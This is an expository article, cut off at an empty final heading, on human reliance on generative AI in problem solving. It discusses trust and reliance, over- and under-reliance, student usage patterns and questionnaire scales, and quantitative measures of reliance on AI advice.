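# Reliance on AI in problem solving: reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use

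## What relying on AI means

Reliance on AI is what a person does with an AI system's output, whether asking for it, accepting it, changing it or discarding it. Engineers and psychologists studied reliance on machines long before chatbots, mostly in aircraft, ships and factories, where people supervise automatic equipment. The subject now concerns far more people, because generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) has spread through ordinary study and office work. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of British undergraduates who use AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026. Because almost all students now use AI, researchers learn little from knowing that a particular student does, so they have turned to studying how people use it and how that affects their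 work and abilities.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that research on AI still builds on, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

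People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbot advice, mentions a case in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how far they relied on the advice.

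### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two basic failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

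Disuse can be a reaction to false alarms rather than stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much of it on such alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. An operator who learns to ignore it will be right about ten times out of eleven but will miss the real fault.

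*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It defines over-reliance as accepting output that is wrong or delegating something that one should not delegate. The second kind can occur even when the AI is right. For example, a student who has a chatbot solve practice problems has over-relied even if every solution is correct, because the problems were meant to give the student practice. Under-reliance is rejecting AI help that would have been right, or never asking for it.

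Calibrated reliance avoids both errors because it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in each case. Matching the system's overall accuracy doesn't help unless the user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a system is right 80 times in 100 and a user accepts 80 of its answers at random, the user will on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 right ones, making 32 mistakes. A user who accepted every answer would make 20.

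Two terms Lee and See used in writing about calibrating trust also apply to reliance. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is whether the trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A writer who lets a chatbot polish sentences but checks every reference it supplies has high functional specificity.

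### Handing over parts of a problem

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines cognitive offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental effort a task requires. Its examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. In comments published by Technology Networks, Risko said that similar principles apply to pen and paper, GPS trackers and smartphones.

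A chatbot can take over nearly any part of solving a problem, whereas a phone reminder takes over a single act of memory, so it helps to ask which part the chatbot is doing. Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, distinguish three stages: identifying the problem, exploring information and generating a solution. If a class has to propose how a university canteen could halve its food waste, identifying the problem means finding out whether the waste arises in the kitchen, on the plates or among unsold meals. Exploring information means learning what other canteens have tried and what it cost them. Generating a solution means choosing a plan, costing it and writing it up.

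A student can hand any one of these stages to a chatbot and keep the others. The choice matters most at the start, because a mistake there affects every later stage. If most of the waste is unsold meals, smaller plates will do little to reduce it, however well the chatbot writes the plan.

### Four students, one chatbot

Suppose that four students in the class give the canteen task to the same chatbot and get the same reply, a tidy plan for smaller plates and pre-ordered meals. The chatbot calculates the yearly saving by multiplying one week's figure by 52, although the canteen opens only 30 weeks a year.

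Ana's use is *reflective*. She compares the reply critically with the plan she has already drafted, rewrites her prompt to ask only about pre-ordering, and uses the new answer to improve her draft. Bilal's use is *cautious*. He checks the reply for errors, spots the 52 and discards the costing. Daniel's use is *thoughtless*. He pasted the assignment sheet into the chatbot unchanged, and he pastes the reply into his report without major changes. Chloe's use is *collaborative*. She takes the reply to her group, where someone who works shifts in the canteen points out that it closes in the vacations, and together they correct the figures. "Collaborative" refers to working with the group, not with the chatbot.

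The four labels come from a questionnaire that Hou and colleagues developed with undergraduates. They describe behaviour rather than types of people, so Ana may well behave like Daniel the night before a deadline. They also don't determine who hands in the best report. Ana was reading for ideas and could easily have missed the 52. If the chatbot had got the costing right, Daniel would have submitted a sound report in a fraction of the time Bilal spent checking.

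### From one recommendation to a long conversation

Researchers developed most of these ideas in a much simpler setting. For example, a doctor judges a scan healthy, a program flags a tumour, and the doctor either keeps or changes that judgment. Later tests show who was right. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it, in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their decision. Because researchers know the correct answer, they can tell in every case whether the person should have followed the advice.

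No such verdict is possible in the canteen task. There may be no first decision to compare with the last one, since people also use a chatbot as their first source or to explore, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out. The reply is long, and parts can be right while others are wrong or a matter of taste. Chatbots can also elaborate, answer objections and restate a position over many turns, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, which notes that such conversations improve reliance in some studies and produce over-reliance on wrong answers in others.

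Users also partly determine what advice they get. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello with an assistant they had given the best next move. The assistant could coach players or give the answer outright to anyone who asked. The solution at a given position was the same for everyone, but the form of the help varied with how players talked to the assistant. A measure that records only whether users accept or reject advice would miss that difference.

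Lee and See treated reliance as switching automation on or off, and admitted that this was a simplification. Hou and colleagues responded by asking students about their behaviour without tying it to right or wrong outcomes. Hossain and Nawmi go further and argue that researchers should treat reliance on generative AI as a repertoire of behaviours rather than a quantity to calibrate against the system's accuracy. This is persuasive for the line of argument in an essay, which has no single correct answer. It is less persuasive for the 52 weeks, because open-ended work also contains many small claims that are either true or false, and researchers can still ask whether the person accepted an error in each of them.

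### With the AI and without it

*Assisted performance* is what people achieve while the AI is available, and *unaided performance* is what they achieve after they lose access to it. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) had already drawn this distinction for earlier technology. It separated effects *with* a technology, which are changes in performance that occur only while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which are more general and last longer.

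In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in one sitting. A randomly chosen 191 of them had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. The last three problems were the same for everyone, and the people who had been given the AI did worse on them and persisted less than the control group.

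Relying on AI can help people complete a task but hurt their learning, because the answer doesn't depend on who carries out the steps, while people learn mainly from the steps they carry out themselves. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) shows this trade-off in a task without AI. In the study, 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could look back often, which offloads the remembering onto the screen, or look rarely and hold more in mind. Half of the students had to wait two seconds each time they opened the original. These students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements more accurately in a surprise test afterwards.

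In a later experiment in the series, however, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew that a memory test was coming almost completely made up for the harm. Apparently, people can put the effort that offloading saves into learning, if they are trying to learn. Copying pictures is very different from planning a canteen, so this is evidence about a mechanism, not about chatbots. Still, it suggests that if Daniel has to cut the waste in a hospital kitchen next month without a chatbot, he will start from almost nothing, while Ana has built at least one such plan herself.

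One can object that nobody will take the chatbot away. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) made a general form of this argument. An engineer designing a bridge thinks with reference tables, design software and colleagues, and Perkins proposed treating the person and these supports together as the unit that thinks and learns. On this view, how readily someone can get at knowledge matters much more than whether it is in their head, and schools that test the person alone are preparing students for a situation they will seldom meet. However, Perkins did not think that people automatically use tools well. He noted that students with word processors mostly fixed spelling and small points of style and hardly ever restructured their texts.

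Ibrahim and colleagues reply that losing speed at mental arithmetic to calculators does little harm, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, the same abilities they need to notice when a model is wrong. The point about reliability weakens as models improve, but the point about judgement is harder to dismiss as long as people are expected to check the output. How much unaided performance matters therefore depends on what the work is for. A canteen manager who needs a plan by Friday may reasonably care only about the plan, but the students are on a course to learn, and their plans will probably never be used.

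## The four patterns and the scale that found them

A simple way to study how people use an AI is to ask who did most of the work. *Human-Generative AI Collaborative Problem Solving* (Zhu, Ong and colleagues, 2024) used this approach at a university in Singapore. In a two-hour class on digital literacy, groups of four to six students designed a maze in a game-like program called 3D Maze and then had to solve it. They could use ChatGPT as they liked. Afterwards, each student described what they and ChatGPT had contributed, and two researchers sorted the answers. Of 79 students, 35 had led the work, 26 had shared it evenly with ChatGPT and 12 had let ChatGPT lead. The other six answers were unclear.

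The students' explanations show that these categories are not very informative. Two students described almost the same division of labour but classified it differently. One called the contributions equal because "I do the instructing and GPT did all the labor work", while the other thought that ChatGPT had contributed more, since "I only needed to give the prompt". Other students took the lead only because ChatGPT performed poorly. Some of its mazes were impossible to solve, and one group gave up on it and designed its own. The proportions also may not hold for the whole course, because only 79 of the 904 students who filled in the survey let the researchers use their answers.

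Who led also didn't predict how well students thought their group had solved the problem. A feeling of having lost control, measured with statements such as "I was just an instrument in the hands of ChatGPT", predicted it weakly.

### Building the questionnaire

Three members of that team, Zhu, Ong and Sudarshan, also worked on the scale by Hou and colleagues, whose questions are about particular acts instead. The researchers wrote these questions, or items, by combining each of the three stages of problem solving (identifying the problem, exploring information and generating a solution) with each of three things students can rely on: the AI, themselves and their peers. In the canteen task, a student exploring information could ask the chatbot what other canteens have tried, read about it herself or ask a group mate who works in one. Without the items about peers, the questionnaire could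 not have revealed collaborative use.

First- and second-year students on a digital literacy course answered the items after finishing a group activity. The researchers collected 1,530 responses after a 3D Maze activity and ran an exploratory factor analysis on 800 of them to look for patterns.

Factor analysis identifies which items measure the same thing. Suppose students who say they pasted the task into the chatbot also tend to say they pasted its reply into their solution, but neither answer helps predict whether they discussed the reply with their group. The two pasting items then belong together, without the discussion item. Researchers compare all the items at once in this way and try to explain the correlations with a few underlying quantities, called factors. An item's *loading* on a factor is a number that shows how closely the two are connected.

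The analysis produced four factors, which the researchers then had to name. Researchers name a factor by reading the items with high loadings on it and choosing a word that fits them. "Thoughtless" is therefore the researchers' judgement on pasting, not the students' own description of themselves.

An exploratory analysis can pick up chance patterns in one sample, so Hou and colleagues followed theirs with two confirmatory analyses. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which items belong to which factor, then compare the correlations this implies with new data. The four factors adequately fitted the 730 maze responses that the researchers had kept back, as well as 1,173 responses from an activity in which students drafted a policy. The policy data were the harder test because the task was so different, but both sets of responses came from the same course at the same university.

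Hou and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .84 for the whole scale. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items. For items on a common scale, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related. With an average correlation of .21, for example, 20 items would give an alpha of .84, but five would give only .57. An alpha of .84 doesn't show that the scale measures a single thing, and Hou and colleagues argue that it measures four.

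The alphas of the four separate subscales are more informative. Hossain and Nawmi, who compared the published scales, report that these alphas are .65 or above. An alpha of .65 is usually taken to mean that about a third of the variation in students' scores is noise. Hou and colleagues recommend the scale to teachers as a diagnostic tool, but that much noise is tolerable only for comparing large classes, not for telling one student that he uses AI thoughtlessly.

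### What each pattern covers

*Reflective use* (revising prompts, reading critically and improving one's own draft) and *cautious use* (spotting errors and discarding bad output) are separate patterns, even though people find errors by reading critically. A student can refine prompts for an hour without noticing a false figure, and another can quickly reject a bad reply but have nothing to replace it with.

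In *thoughtless use*, a student pastes the task into a chatbot, relying on it to define the problem, and copies out the reply, relying on it for the solution. The label fits copying the reply better than pasting in the task. Pasting in the assignment sheet can be a sensible way to give the chatbot the exact requirements, and a student who does this may still question everything in the reply.

*Collaborative use* concerns group mates. The name is easy to misread because many researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, use "collaboration" for work between a person and an AI. A student who talks to a chatbot at length but never shows a classmate the result should score low on collaborative use on this scale.

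Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the items may not adequately capture cautious use or reliance on AI to identify the problem. The scale could therefore miss an important kind of reliance at the identification stage. Suppose a student asks a chatbot what causes most of the canteen's waste, believes the answer and does everything else herself. Her thoughtless score could be low because she has pasted nothing, even though the rest of her plan depends on the chatbot's answer.

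### Four scores for each person

The scale gives every student four scores, and a high score on one pattern doesn't rule out a high score on another. In the maze activity, Ana might rewrite her prompts carefully while designing the route, then paste in the chatbot's layout for the river without looking at it. She would rightly score high on both reflective and thoughtless use. When Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 American students about their writing, all of them also described several patterns of use, which varied with the task and the situation.

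Hou and colleagues also found that scores for reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use were all significantly higher in the maze activity than in the policy activity. Reflective and thoughtless use therefore cannot be opposite ends of a single dimension, because a higher average for one would then mean a lower average for the other.

A likely explanation is that students used the AI more for the maze. Someone who hardly opens the chatbot has few prompts to revise, few replies to paste and little to discuss with the group, so all three scores will be low. Each score therefore reflects both how much a student used the AI and how. Comparing a student's four scores with one another reveals more about how they used it than looking at any one score alone.

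The amount of use also stands out when researchers do sort students into groups. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning*, Manikonda, Si and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 students on 12 AI-related courses at an American university and grouped them by their answers to 60 questions. One group used AI heavily, one lightly and two moderately. This was the most obvious difference among the four groups, though the two moderate groups also differed in how much benefit they reported.

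Hou and colleagues found some patterns to be higher in the maze activity, but not cautious use. If students used the AI more there, their caution apparently didn't increase in proportion. Perhaps they felt less need to check the chatbot's work because they would discover a faulty maze when they tried to solve it, whereas a weak policy can look fine when read. The two activities differed in too many ways for the comparison to show whether this is the reason.

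### A second scale, built from theory

Hossain and Nawmi defined their patterns first and then wrote items to match, rather than collecting answers and naming the factors that emerged. Their Generative AI Reliance Types Scale (GenAI-RTS) concerns academic writing and is based on how much control writers keep over the thinking and how much of the writing they hand over to AI.

The result was four types of reliance. *Strategic* reliance is planning how to use the AI and checking what it produces. *Instrumental* reliance is delegating limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence or condensing a source. *Dependent* reliance is handing over all the work and accepting the result. *Dialogic* reliance is developing ideas through a back-and-forth with the AI, which many people would call collaboration.

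Three faculty experts reviewed 25 draft items, and the researchers dropped five. Then 382 undergraduates at an American university rated the remaining 20 items on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the ratings to compare six possible structures. They relied mainly on the comparative fit index (CFI), which is the share of a baseline model's misfit that the tested model removes. The baseline model assumes that no two items are related. A perfect model scores 1, and researchers usually want at least .90.

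The model with the four types Hossain and Nawmi had predicted scored only .795, leaving about 20% of the misfit in place. A five-factor model, which split Strategic reliance into planning ("Deliberate Use") and checking ("Critical Evaluation"), scored .916, leaving about 8%.

The four-factor model failed because students who check the AI's output don't necessarily plan their use of it. On average, students agreed that they checked (5.11 out of 7) but not that they planned (3.54), and the two had a correlation of only .30. The checking items were closely related to one another. The items on verifying facts and judging logical consistency had loadings of .81 and .89, which multiply to give a predicted correlation of .72 between them. Because the four-factor model combined checking and planning in a single Strategic factor, it could not predict correlations that strong among the checking items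 without also predicting strong ones between checking and planning, which the data don't contain.

Hossain and Nawmi point out that Hou and colleagues' data had split in much the same place, between reflective and cautious use. The two teams used different methods and tasks in different countries, so their agreement is better evidence than another survey on the same course would have been. However, the match is loose, as a comparison of the two scales shows.

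| Hou and colleagues | Hossain and Nawmi | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | Deliberate Use, and partly Dialogic | Reflective use is about revising prompts and drafts; Deliberate Use is about setting goals and times |
| Cautious | Critical Evaluation | Critical Evaluation also includes looking for bias and revising heavily |
| Thoughtless | Dependent | Dependent reliance also includes unease at starting without the AI |
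| Collaborative | No equivalent | Hou and colleagues studied group work, while essays are usually individual |
| No equivalent | Instrumental | Rephrasing and summarising come up constantly in essays |

Critical reading, for instance, counts towards reflective use on one scale but would fit best under Critical Evaluation on the other. Both teams have good evidence that managing one's use of AI is different from checking its output, but they haven't shown that their scales measure the same two things.

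The case for separating Instrumental from Dialogic reliance is weaker. The two had a correlation of .77, so students who did one usually did the other. A model that merged them scored .781 for fit, and the four-factor model, which differs only in keeping them apart, scored .795, an improvement of just .014. Hossain and Nawmi defend the distinction by comparing .781 with .916, but that comparison is less fair because the merged model also combined planning and checking. Students who leaned most towards Instrumental or Dialogic reliance did give different answers about whether AI made their writing more original, so this fine distinction may still be useful.

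Critical Evaluation and Dependent reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.09, which is perhaps the most useful result. In this sample, how much a student handed over to AI was a very poor guide to how much she checked, though teachers might expect the students who hand over the most to check the least. One student may take whole paragraphs from a chatbot and look up every reference, while another writes her own essay but never verifies a date she got from it. If so, persuading students to use AI less will not by itself teach them to check it.

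The true correlation may be more negative. One Dependent item is about rarely questioning the AI's accuracy, and one Critical Evaluation item is about verifying its facts, so agreeing with both is close to a contradiction. But some people tend to agree with any questionnaire item, and they would score high on both, which would hide some of the opposition between the factors. Hossain and Nawmi repeated their analyses without 28 students who gave long runs of identical answers, and the two factors stayed clearly separate. That exclusion would not remove people with a milder tendency to agree. The data are good evidence that checking and outsourcing are not opposite ends of a single scale, but weaker evidence that they are unrelated.

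### Reliance and dependence

Another family of questionnaires measures dependence on AI, which is closer to a compulsion than to a way of working. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes one such scale, tested on 1,333 people. Its three factors are preoccupation with the AI, negative consequences of using it and withdrawal. Hossain and Nawmi argue for distinguishing dependence from reliance, because a student may hand whole tasks to AI without any emotional attachment to it. Daniel, who pasted his whole canteen report, might not mind if the chatbot were down and copy from a friend instead, while a careful user who checks every line might feel lost without it.

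Some questionnaires blur the distinction between reliance and dependence. The dependence scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu has items on feeling uncomfortable when not allowed to use AI, but also on copying its content without changes, which is almost exactly what Hou and colleagues call thoughtless use. *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale* defines reliance as a degree of dependence. Two studies may therefore both report on "reliance" when one measured copying and the other distress, and readers can tell only by reading the items.

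### How far to believe the answers

Both reliance scales depend on what students say about themselves. Hou and colleagues compared the answers with students' chat histories, but only for high-scoring groups. This check can show that students who report a behaviour really do it, but not that the others don't. For thoughtless use, the low scorers are the bigger worry, because few students will want to admit to it. Later studies measure reliance from the chats themselves.

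The interviews by Hossain and Nawmi suggest the worry is justified. Seven of the 14 students said they had handed all their work over to AI, but all seven described this as a past habit. They may have changed, or they may have been embarrassed to admit they still did it. In the survey, Dependent reliance was the highest score for only 17 of the 382 students.

Low scores for AI use can mislead too. One interviewee had cut back on AI after a disputed accusation of cheating, not because of a plan for learning, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the two motives. For this reason, Hossain and Nawmi warn against using their scale to look for misconduct.

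Self-ratings have also done poorly in research on AI knowledge. Verí pooled three studies that had asked people how much they knew about AI and also tested them on it. The ratings were almost useless as a guide to test scores, with a correlation of .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156). All three studies came from one research programme, and they measured knowledge, not reliance. Students can probably remember whether they pasted an answer an hour ago more easily than they can judge their own expertise. This gives the Hou scale, which students fill in straight after a task, an advantage over the GenAI-RTS, which asks about their general habits.

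Self-reports can do much better than this. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use that includes items on verifying what the AI says. People who scored higher on it used more varied ways of verifying information and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. The reliance scales need the same kind of test, comparing what people say with what they then do.

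If men and women understand an item differently, their scores may differ even when their behaviour doesn't. Hossain and Nawmi tested for this and found that their items worked alike for men and women, for students whose parents had and hadn't been to university, and for science and other majors. They say nobody had tested the Hou scale this way. Hou and colleagues developed that scale with high-performing students at a single university and want to test it in schools and with other kinds of student.

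### Links to results

Hou and colleagues' questionnaire does not measure outcomes, so researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether reflective use produces better work than thoughtless use or teaches students more. They would need to compare the scores with a separate measure of results, and no published study appears to have done so with grades or the quality of solutions. Hou (2025) uses the scale to study how critical thinking and trust relate to the four patterns, which concerns the causes of reliance rather than its effects.

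*How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn* (Petrova, 2026) describes the nearest substitute, a survey by Hui Zhao and Huijuan Gu of 487 undergraduates in the Chinese province of Henan. Students who reported more thoughtless use also reported less confidence in their abilities, less motivation and less skill at directing their own learning. The survey can't establish the harm claimed in the headline, because the researchers questioned everyone only once. Students who already lacked confidence may have turned to AI for that reason.

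The wording of the questions may also explain part of the result. One of the items on thoughtless use asked students whether they felt AI was better than they were at learning and solving problems. This item measures students' beliefs about their own ability, so those who doubt themselves will tend to agree with it and to score low on academic confidence, however they use AI.

Hossain and Nawmi did ask about results, but only about the benefits students thought they got from AI. Dependent reliance correlated at .64 with feeling capable as a writer when using AI, so the students who handed over the most tended to feel most capable with the tool. This correlation doesn't show how well they wrote with or without it.

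Manikonda and colleagues came closer to separating benefits from harms, although they too relied on students' own accounts. They distinguished *cognitive reliance*, using AI for mental work such as organising information or breaking down a problem, from *early reliance*, turning to AI before having thought about the problem, searched for information or asked an instructor. With other factors held constant, students who reported more early reliance reported more academic benefit, such as better grades and a more manageable workload. They also reported more harm, such as stress, lower motivation and damage to their critical thinking. Cognitive reliance, by contrast, was associated with positive effects such as saving time and getting unstuck.

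The link between early reliance and harm was stronger among students who said they were good at evaluating AI output. Perhaps these students are better at noticing what they lose by asking too soon. The result suggests that checking the output may not make up for skipping one's own first attempt. The four patterns hardly capture when a student turns to AI. A student can earn a high reflective score by revising her prompts and reading every reply critically, even if she didn't think about the problem before opening the chatbot.

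Researchers could test the four scores directly with the maze activity by recording whether each group solved its maze and how long it took. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues called for future studies to use objective performance data and logs of students' work.

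## Scoring reliance by whether the AI was right

In the judge-advisor design, people answer before and after seeing an AI's advice, so researchers can score reliance without asking people how they work. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, used a typical version. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

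Researchers need the first answer to measure the influence of the advice. From the final answer alone, they could not tell someone the AI had misled from someone who would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task, however, because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore treat results from this design as an approximation of ordinary behaviour. In many real decisions, people see the problem and the advice together, a situation Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyse in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Researchers can then still count how often people accept right and wrong advice, but they can't see whether anyone changed their mind.

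### How far an estimate moves

If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a canteen throws away 100 kg of food a week, an AI estimates 200 kg, and the person settles on 140 kg. They have moved 40 kg across the 100 kg gap between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if they had ignored the AI and 1 if they had adopted its estimate.

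Averages in recent experiments are close to this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people revising forecasts put a mean weight of 0.38 on advice from an "enterprise" AI. When they saw recommendations from that AI and a personal one together, their first forecasts carried about a third of the weight in the final ones. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), about 28% to 40% of the difference between the recommendations people received appeared in their final portfolios. Most people moved in the recommended direction but kept considerable weight on their first judgement. Psychologists had found the same habit in people advised by other people.

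An average of 0.38 can result from everyone moving about a third of the way towards the advice, or from about a third of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it. The formula also doesn't include the right answer. The person who settled on 140 kg moved too little if the canteen really wastes 190 kg, but too much if it wastes 110 kg.

### Switching and holding firm

A person can't move a yes-or-no answer partway toward the AI's, so researchers count switches instead. They usually count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, because someone who agreed from the start gives no sign of having relied on the AI. The *switch fraction*, one of the measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of these disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Whether a high switch fraction is good or bad depends on whether the AI was usually right.

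Schemmer and colleagues therefore split the disagreements according to who was right, and calculate two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with the person wrong and the AI right in which the person switches.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with the person right and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm.

A person who always took the better answer would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. The under-reliance rate is 1 − RAIR, and the over-reliance rate is 1 − RSR.

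In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their minds. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, RAIR, the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected after right advice, was 29.6%. RSR, the share of initially right answers that they kept after wrong advice, was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

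Together, however, the two ratios suggest that participants resisted bad advice mostly because they resisted advice in general. An RSR of 71.9% means that they switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the cases in which it was wrong and they were right. They switched about as often, in 29.6% of cases, when it was right and they were wrong. If someone switched at random, the two ratios would add up to 1, and here they add up to 1.015.

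Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.9%, and their RSR was almost the same, at 69.5%, so they did distinguish a little between correct and incorrect advice, though the evidence for the rise in RAIR is borderline (*p* = .05). By contrast, people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice.

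A study that reported only one of the ratios could easily mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. A researcher who looked only at RAIR would recommend the examples and miss the drop in RSR.

A single combined score doesn't solve this problem, because if an AI is usually right, people can raise the score just by accepting more of what it says. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

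### A hundred questions

The number of mistakes that result from a given RAIR and RSR depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 60 right alone, while an AI gets 80 right. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so she is right 60% of the time whether or not the AI is. Both are then right on 48 questions (60% of 80), only she is right on 12 (60% of 20), only the AI is right on 32, and both are wrong on 8.

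If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 80. If she can tell perfectly who is right, she gets 92, because nobody can rescue the eight questions that both get wrong. Now give her a RAIR of .75 and an RSR of .50. She keeps the 48, gains 24 of the 32 by switching and saves 6 of the 12 by holding firm:

48 + 24 + 6 = 78

This is far better than the 60 she would get alone, but worse than accepting all the AI's answers. She switched to the AI's answer in 30 of the 44 disagreements. If she had picked 30 at random, she would have scored about 74. Her judgement adds four points to that, but she would need to add more than six to beat the AI.

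Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, note that help from an AI can be useful without reaching this standard, as it is here, and many real teams fall short of it. To find what this person would need, compare her gains over the AI with her losses. She gains a point whenever she holds firm and is right, and loses one whenever she holds firm and is wrong. She beats the AI only if

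12 × RSR > 32 × (1 − RAIR)

With an RSR of .50 the left side is 6, so 1 − RAIR must be below 6/32, and RAIR must exceed .8125. Schemmer and colleagues give the general rule, which replaces 12 with the number of cases in which only the person is right and 32 with the number in which only the AI is right. The rule means that the AI must have been wrong on more than half of the answers she overrides. She overrides 14 and is right on 6 of them, fewer than half.

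If the AI instead gets 95 right and errors are independent, both are right on 57 questions, only the person on 3, only the AI on 38, and both are wrong on 2. Perfect judgement would give 98, so she can add at most 3 points to the AI's score. With an RSR of .50, she needs a RAIR above about .96 to beat the AI alone. If she keeps her old habits, she will get 87, nine more than before. But that is eight fewer than the AI alone, a wider gap than with the weaker AI.

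Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit on overrides that holds however good the person's judgement is. An AI that is right 95 times in 100 makes only five errors, so someone who overrides more than ten of its answers must replace more right answers than wrong ones and do worse than the AI. With her old habits, this person would override 11. For the AI that is right 80 times, the limit is 40, and her 14 overrides were well within it. She did worse than that AI because she overrode more right answers than wrong ones.

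### When the errors are not independent

The assumption that the person and the AI make errors independently will often be false. If some questions are harder than others, both will tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose the person still gets 60 right and the first AI 80, but she answers correctly only 4 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong. Perfect judgement would now give only 84. If she gets all 20 right, perhaps because she knows things the AI cannot know, perfect judgement would give 100.

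| | AI 80, independent | AI 95, independent | AI 80, shared errors | AI 80, opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 57 | 56 | 40 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 38 | 24 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| Always accepting | 80 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Perfect judgement | 92 | 98 | 84 | 100 |
| RAIR .75 and RSR .50 | 78 | 87 | 76 | 80 |
| RAIR needed if RSR is .50 | .8125 | .96 | .92 | .75 |

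The person's accuracy when working alone is 60 in every column, so testing people and AIs separately is not enough to predict how much they can gain from working together. Researchers also need to know how much the person's errors overlap with the AI's.

The table holds the person's habits constant, but real people's habits may change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people soon relied too much on a highly capable AI and too little on a weaker one. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes an answer that already matches the AI's.

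### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong answers

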